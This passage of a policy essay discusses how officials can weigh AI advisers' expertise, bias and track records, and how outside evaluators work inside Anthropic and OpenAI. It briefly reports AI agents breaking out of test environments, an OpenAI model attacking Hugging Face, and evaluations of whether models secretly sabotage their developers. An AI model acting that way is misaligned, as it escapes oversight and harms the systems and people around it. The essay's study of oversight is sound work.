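Contractors' staff are mostly exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees, which is how Operation Warp Speed's scientific chief could keep his drug company shares. The researcher with $3 million in options could therefore start work without giving them up, and that is the main objection to this route. Contracting officers are supposed to watch for suppliers that use one contract to gain an unfair advantage in the next, but they may not notice when a researcher giving a technical explanation is a little too quick to blame a customer.

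Federal guidance tries to guard against this by letting contractors advise but not make decisions that belong to the government. It also requires an agency to keep enough expert staff to evaluate contractors' work and come up with alternatives. A standby contract is therefore safer for an agency that already has a few good evaluators than for one that signed it because it had none.

### What governments had done by late 2026

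The Justice Department's opinion on company shares is the closest the United States has come to these proposals. Its reasoning applies beyond the Tech Force, and Kevin Hennecken, who leads the programme, wrote that OPM would use the new flexibility for other temporary schemes. OPM's shared lists also let agencies choose from one pool of screened candidates instead of each starting its own search, and a reserve would need to do the same. Kupor said in November that the Tech Force would add recruitment drives for particular departments (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). A drive to recruit AI evaluators for CAISSI would be sensible.

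These measures all bring people in for a year or more, so they do not help a government that needs someone within days. The proposed AI Talent Act in Congress, which would simplify hiring for permanent AI posts, has the same limit. But having more specialists on the permanent staff would reduce the number a government has to find in an emergency.

Britain's October budget set aside £40 million in new money for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond when AI agents go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Because this is a standing team, its staff would already have contracts and clearances when an incident happens. But the unit will have to recruit from the same small group of people as the AI Security Institute, which is also expanding.

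## How can officials who are not experts tell when to distrust their advisers?

A minister who has hired good AI specialists still cannot check most of what they say. Deferring to them can go wrong in three ways. An adviser may be mistaken, and everyone else the minister consults may be mistaken for the same reason. An adviser may answer a question outside their field, which leads to technical deference, or letting technologists settle matters of economics, law or values. Or an adviser may share the interests or outlook of the companies being judged.

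### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose three advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). A minister who follows the majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time. If the advisers always make the same mistakes, the minister is right only 70 per cent of the time.

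Shared errors also make agreement misleading. If three independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, they are all wrong in only 2.7 per cent of cases, and when they agree, they are right about 93 per cent of the time. Advisers who make the same errors always agree, but they are right only 70 per cent of the time. A minister who mistakes such advisers for independent ones would put the risk of error at about 7 per cent when it is 30 per cent.

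The philosopher Alvin Goldman argues in *Experts* (2001) that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A follower who agrees 80 per cent of the time whether the first is right or wrong adds nothing. But a second expert who looks hard for holes in the first's reasoning and finds none does add evidence, even without starting from scratch, because they could have reached a different answer.

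This is a reason not to hire everyone from a few companies or networks. Three evaluators who trained at one laboratory have probably used the same tests and learned the same ideas about which failures matter, much as the Fed's economists shared a blind spot before 2008. If two of them always agree, they will also outvote any outsider who joins them.

An outsider can be useful even if they are less accurate than the insiders. Say the insiders are right 70 per cent of the time and an independent outsider 60 per cent. The insiders are then right 78 per cent of the time when the outsider agrees with them, but only 61 per cent when the outsider disagrees. The minister should follow the insiders either way, but disagreement is a good reason to choose a measure the government can reverse.

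Advisers from different professions can still make the same mistake. In July 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the results. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 39 per cent, and machine-learning experts 38 per cent, but the programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI. A minister who had consulted both professions in early 2025 would have received nearly the same wrong forecast from each. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is no guide to how they affect programmers now.

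### Questions outside the adviser's field

The main case against technical deference comes from Matthew Mittelsteadt, a computer scientist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023), he complained that American officials were handing AI policy to technologists almost by reflex. On the White House's National AI Advisory Committee, for example, 22 of the 26 members were technologists, academic computer scientists or Silicon Valley executives. Such people can explain how a model works but have no special knowledge of copyright, schools or the labour market.

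Mittelsteadt's best example is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force. Congress set it up in 2020 to study whether the government should give researchers and students shared computing power and data, and required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. The project grew out of a largely economic worry that the cost of computing kept people outside the big technology companies from working on AI. The task force's 104-page report has detailed plans for running the resource but only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. He thinks economists would have asked whether the problem existed, and cites market research indicating that computing costs are mostly not a substantial barrier to entering the market.

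The criticism about the two paragraphs is fair. The market research is less convincing, because a university laboratory may be unable to afford an experiment even if new companies can raise the money to compete. Mittelsteadt also says the resource may have been a good idea anyway. The example therefore shows that the task force skipped a question, but not that it reached the wrong answer.

The economist Tyler Cowen made a broader argument that spring, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned about the technology's dangers. Cowen (2023), in *Second-guess AI 'experts'*, compared AI researchers to the public-health officials of the pandemic, whose training led them to put safety above everything else. He wanted a cost-benefit analysis that included AI's potential benefits to medicine and the risks to America of pausing. He also suggested that perhaps nobody was an expert on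 how multiple AI systems would check and balance one another, which would take political science as well as computer science, and that most people were arguing from their prior beliefs.

Cowen is right that inventing a technology does not make someone an authority on unemployment. But his argument also applies to economists, because whether an AI agent will break out of a test environment is a technical question. Economists had no particular insight into it when agents began doing so in 2026. Cowen also took some comfort from how few national security specialists had resigned in alarm, but this is weak evidence because most of them had not studied AI.

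People often reply to both men that governments have too few technologists, not too many. Mittelsteadt largely accepts this, citing a survey in which 87 per cent of government leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources. He objects only to technologists crowding out everyone else at the top. The shortage has looked more serious since then, given who leads the Super Intelligence Force and how small CAISSI's budget is. Government technologists can find problems that companies miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers discovered two security flaws in one of the company's agents that year.

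Both complaints can be true of the same department. If it has only one AI specialist, officials will tend to ask that person every question about AI, including those about jobs and copyright. Having an economist nearby might fix this, but adding a second technologist would not.

Officials can also split the question before asking it. Penn State's course notes *Expert Judgments* describe it as standard practice to break a complex judgement into simpler ones and to keep technical judgements apart from value judgements as far as possible. "Should we delay this model?" could become four questions. An evaluator can say whether the model helps a novice attack a water plant. An intelligence analyst can estimate how many people would try, and an economist can estimate the cost of a three-month delay. The minister has to decide how much risk the public should bear, and an adviser who answers that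 question unasked is going beyond their expertise.

### Advisers who think like the companies

Capture means that a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, through money, staff or a shared outlook. Money is the easiest of these to see. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have paid mainly for studies of their more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that anyone cheated. But a layperson who knew only who had paid for each study would have had good reason to be more sceptical of the company-sponsored ones.

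Conflict-of-interest law deals mostly with money of this kind. It does little about an adviser who has sold every share but, after six years at a laboratory, still assumes that a company's internal tests are thorough and that its engineers would speak up. Goldman thinks a bias that a whole field shares is the hardest for laypeople to detect, because the other experts they might consult have it too. Researchers may also exaggerate their findings to outsiders when their field is competing for funds.

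Officials can have reason to distrust advisers who fear AI as well as those who sell it. Many safety researchers chose the work because they expected a catastrophe, and critics have raised a similar worry about who funds fellows in Congress. A minister could therefore also consult someone from neither group, such as a hospital security chief who has to deal with the consequences.

Advice that goes against the adviser's own interest deserves extra weight, but officials can easily misjudge what that interest is. In November 2026 an Anthropic co-founder agreed publicly that AI was speeding up the company's research. This sounds like an admission of risk, but investors might find faster progress attractive, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

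### Goldman's tests, applied to AI

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other experts' ratings, signs of bias, and track records. Agreement among AI experts is of limited use because so many of them have worked together. Signs of bias are more useful, at least when the bias is financial.

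A minister who cannot check most of the technical claims in an argument between advisers can still notice whether each side answers the other. Suppose one adviser says a model could break into a large bank, and another objects that nobody was defending the network in the test. If the first adviser still has no reply the next day, the minister has some reason to doubt the claim, even without understanding the attack. Companies can afford to send practised speakers, and Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick and polished answers, which such speakers can produce without knowing more.

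Credentials are a poor guide to whether an adviser can be trusted, because degrees count for little in AI and many of the people best able to rate an evaluator work for the firms that the evaluator tests.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone can sometimes check later a claim that only experts can judge today. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Most AI evaluators have had only a few years to build a record. The speed of the field partly makes up for this, since a prediction that attackers will get round a safeguard within a month can be checked after a month.

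Advisers will have a much thinner track record on the questions that worry ministers most. The Critic's *Up with expertise, down with experts*, a sceptical article about advice to British governments, argues that experience improves judgement only where there are clear answers and rapid feedback. Cattle auctioneers get both and are good at valuing calves, whereas specialists on China get little feedback about their forecasts of war. Predicting a rare AI disaster is more like predicting a war, because if a government heeds a warning and nothing happens, it may never learn whether the warning was right.

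Where advisers' track records are short, Goldman suggests also trusting people whom proven experts have trained or recommended. This would help a government find more advisers in a young field, but they would be less independent of one another. A government that chose a whole team this way could learn little more from three advisers than from one.

### Letting the experts disagree in public

*Policymaking During Crises* (Moore and MacKenzie, 2020), an article by two political scientists in the medical journal *The BMJ*, argued that governments should publish their advisers' disagreements. A committee could issue a short minority report alongside its main advice, or take a vote. Expert committees at the US National Institutes of Health have voted on whether substances cause cancer, and the votes showed that judgments of the risk varied by discipline. More ambitious proposals include a standing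 committee whose members are not chosen by politicians, and a tribunal at which rival experts question one another.

Moore and MacKenzie expect two political benefits. Ministers would find it harder to present their choice as the only one consistent with the science, and easier to change course, because the reasons for the other option would already be public. The second benefit matters a good deal for AI, where a new model can make last month's decision look wrong.

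Moore and MacKenzie cite research in which giving people numerical estimates of uncertainty made them more aware of it without appreciably reducing their trust. This is some evidence against the usual fear that open disagreement destroys public trust, but two government scientists contradicting each other during an emergency is much more unsettling than a margin of error. There is also Jonathan Van-Tam's objection from the pandemic that a prime minister may just pick one adviser to believe. Advisers who write a minority report should therefore give their reasons and say what evidence would settle the dispute. Hospitals could make little use of the dispute over RSA in December 2026 because the evidence was secret.

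The economist Robin Hanson doubts that officials take in careful advice at all. On the blog Overcoming Bias, he describes answering a White House request for ideas on AI policy. He had some, including insurance against losing one's job to robots and a scheme to make developers liable if an AI system ran out of control, but he told the White House to do nothing. He expected officials and the public to reduce anything he wrote to one question, "is there a problem here?", and thought that a yes would lead to bad laws.

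Hanson's prediction may well be right about public debate, though he offers no test of it. But his answer left out part of his opinion, which is a problem for officials. An expert who fears AI has the same reason to drop every qualification and answer yes. An official then hears the two experts contradict each other, even though both might support the same insurance scheme.

Private conversation with an in-house expert leaves more room for detail. An official can ask, "If I had already decided to act, what would you have me do?" That question would probably have brought out Hanson's ideas. Advice can also be conditional. METR, a nonprofit, suggested in its submission on the US AI Action Plan that government prepare to require reporting, outside oversight and better security once models passed certain thresholds. Conditional advice is harder to reduce to a yes or a no, but somebody has to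 keep checking whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### Challenge teams and recorded forecasts

A government can assign a few people to argue against the main advice before a minister acts on it. There is little direct evidence that this works in AI policy. Moore and MacKenzie point to behavioural research suggesting that groups judge arguments better when somebody challenges those arguments, and they think it can help even if the challenger disagrees only for the sake of disagreeing.

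The team has to be good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. In an invented example, 30 of 100 recommendations are wrong. A good team objects to 18 of the wrong ones and 14 of the right ones, so it catches most of the errors and a little over half of its objections are justified. A team with the same training as the advisers might catch only 6 of the errors while still objecting to 14 of the right recommendations. Fewer than a third of its objections would then be justified, and the minister would soon stop listening.

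The challenge team also needs to see the evidence behind the advice. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it saw a draft of the company's internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A team with only a two-page summary could do little more than criticise the summary. Since such a review takes time, a government might save it for decisions that are hard to reverse and for advice that ministers find suspiciously convenient, as SAGE's gradual approach was in March 2020.

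An easier check is to record an adviser's forecasts. The adviser writes down a prediction, a date and a probability, and someone checks it later. The Critic argues that experts are slower than politicians to admit mistakes because their influence depends on being right. A written forecast makes a mistake harder to explain away.

The experts can err in either direction. In 2025 they had expected too much help from AI tools. In 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. That November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Greenblatt was probably too cautious, though his highest figure matches the bottom of METR's range. A forecast needs an exact measure as well as a date so that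 people can agree on whether it was right.

Officials also need many forecasts to tell a good adviser from a mediocre one. An adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time has about a 15 per cent chance of looking excellent by getting at least nine out of ten questions right. With 50 questions, the chance of getting at least 45 right is less than one in a thousand. Advisers could build such a record within a year or two by regularly making small forecasts, such as which tests the next AI model will pass. Success at these would be weaker evidence that they can predict what criminals will do with the model.

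### Private evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require them to remove information in narrow, agreed categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

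Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). An official could judge any outside report by the same four conditions. The evaluator METR is fairly independent, since it runs on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. But Anthropic chose METR. The company compares the arrangement to bank examination and, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

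METR's November report on Anthropic, produced under a separate, earlier arrangement, shows the value and limits of such access. After about 11 weeks with internal data, METR concluded that the company's public risk report understated how much its progress was accelerating, which no outsider could have found. But Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who had agreed with many of METR's conclusions, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. He defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

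OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors, whose terms thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
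- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
- Transluce is checking the quality of the company's alignment tests, over about six weeks. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

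Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Assessors also cannot read the company's internal chat, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to staff, according to a safety researcher in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

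The harshest criticism comes from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), which argues that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, so a reader applying Goldman's test for bias should discount the tone, but the published terms support much of the complaint. Goodfire's position is the most awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the idea down, but a firm that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

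Time is also short. After OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Two teams that use the same AI model to read their evidence could also make the same mistakes, even if they work separately.

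A minister should therefore read the section on scope and redactions before the conclusions. "We found no sign of sabotage in one training run" is reassuring about that run but is little evidence about the company's other models. Government testers with security clearances might also be able to read the evidence a company removes from the public version. Neither company has promised them this access, but a law could require it.

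Governments also need to track how often they hear from the same people. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and, according to its home page, is a partner of the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. If all four bodies reach the same conclusion about a model, a minister should ask how much of the work METR did before counting that as four independent opinions.
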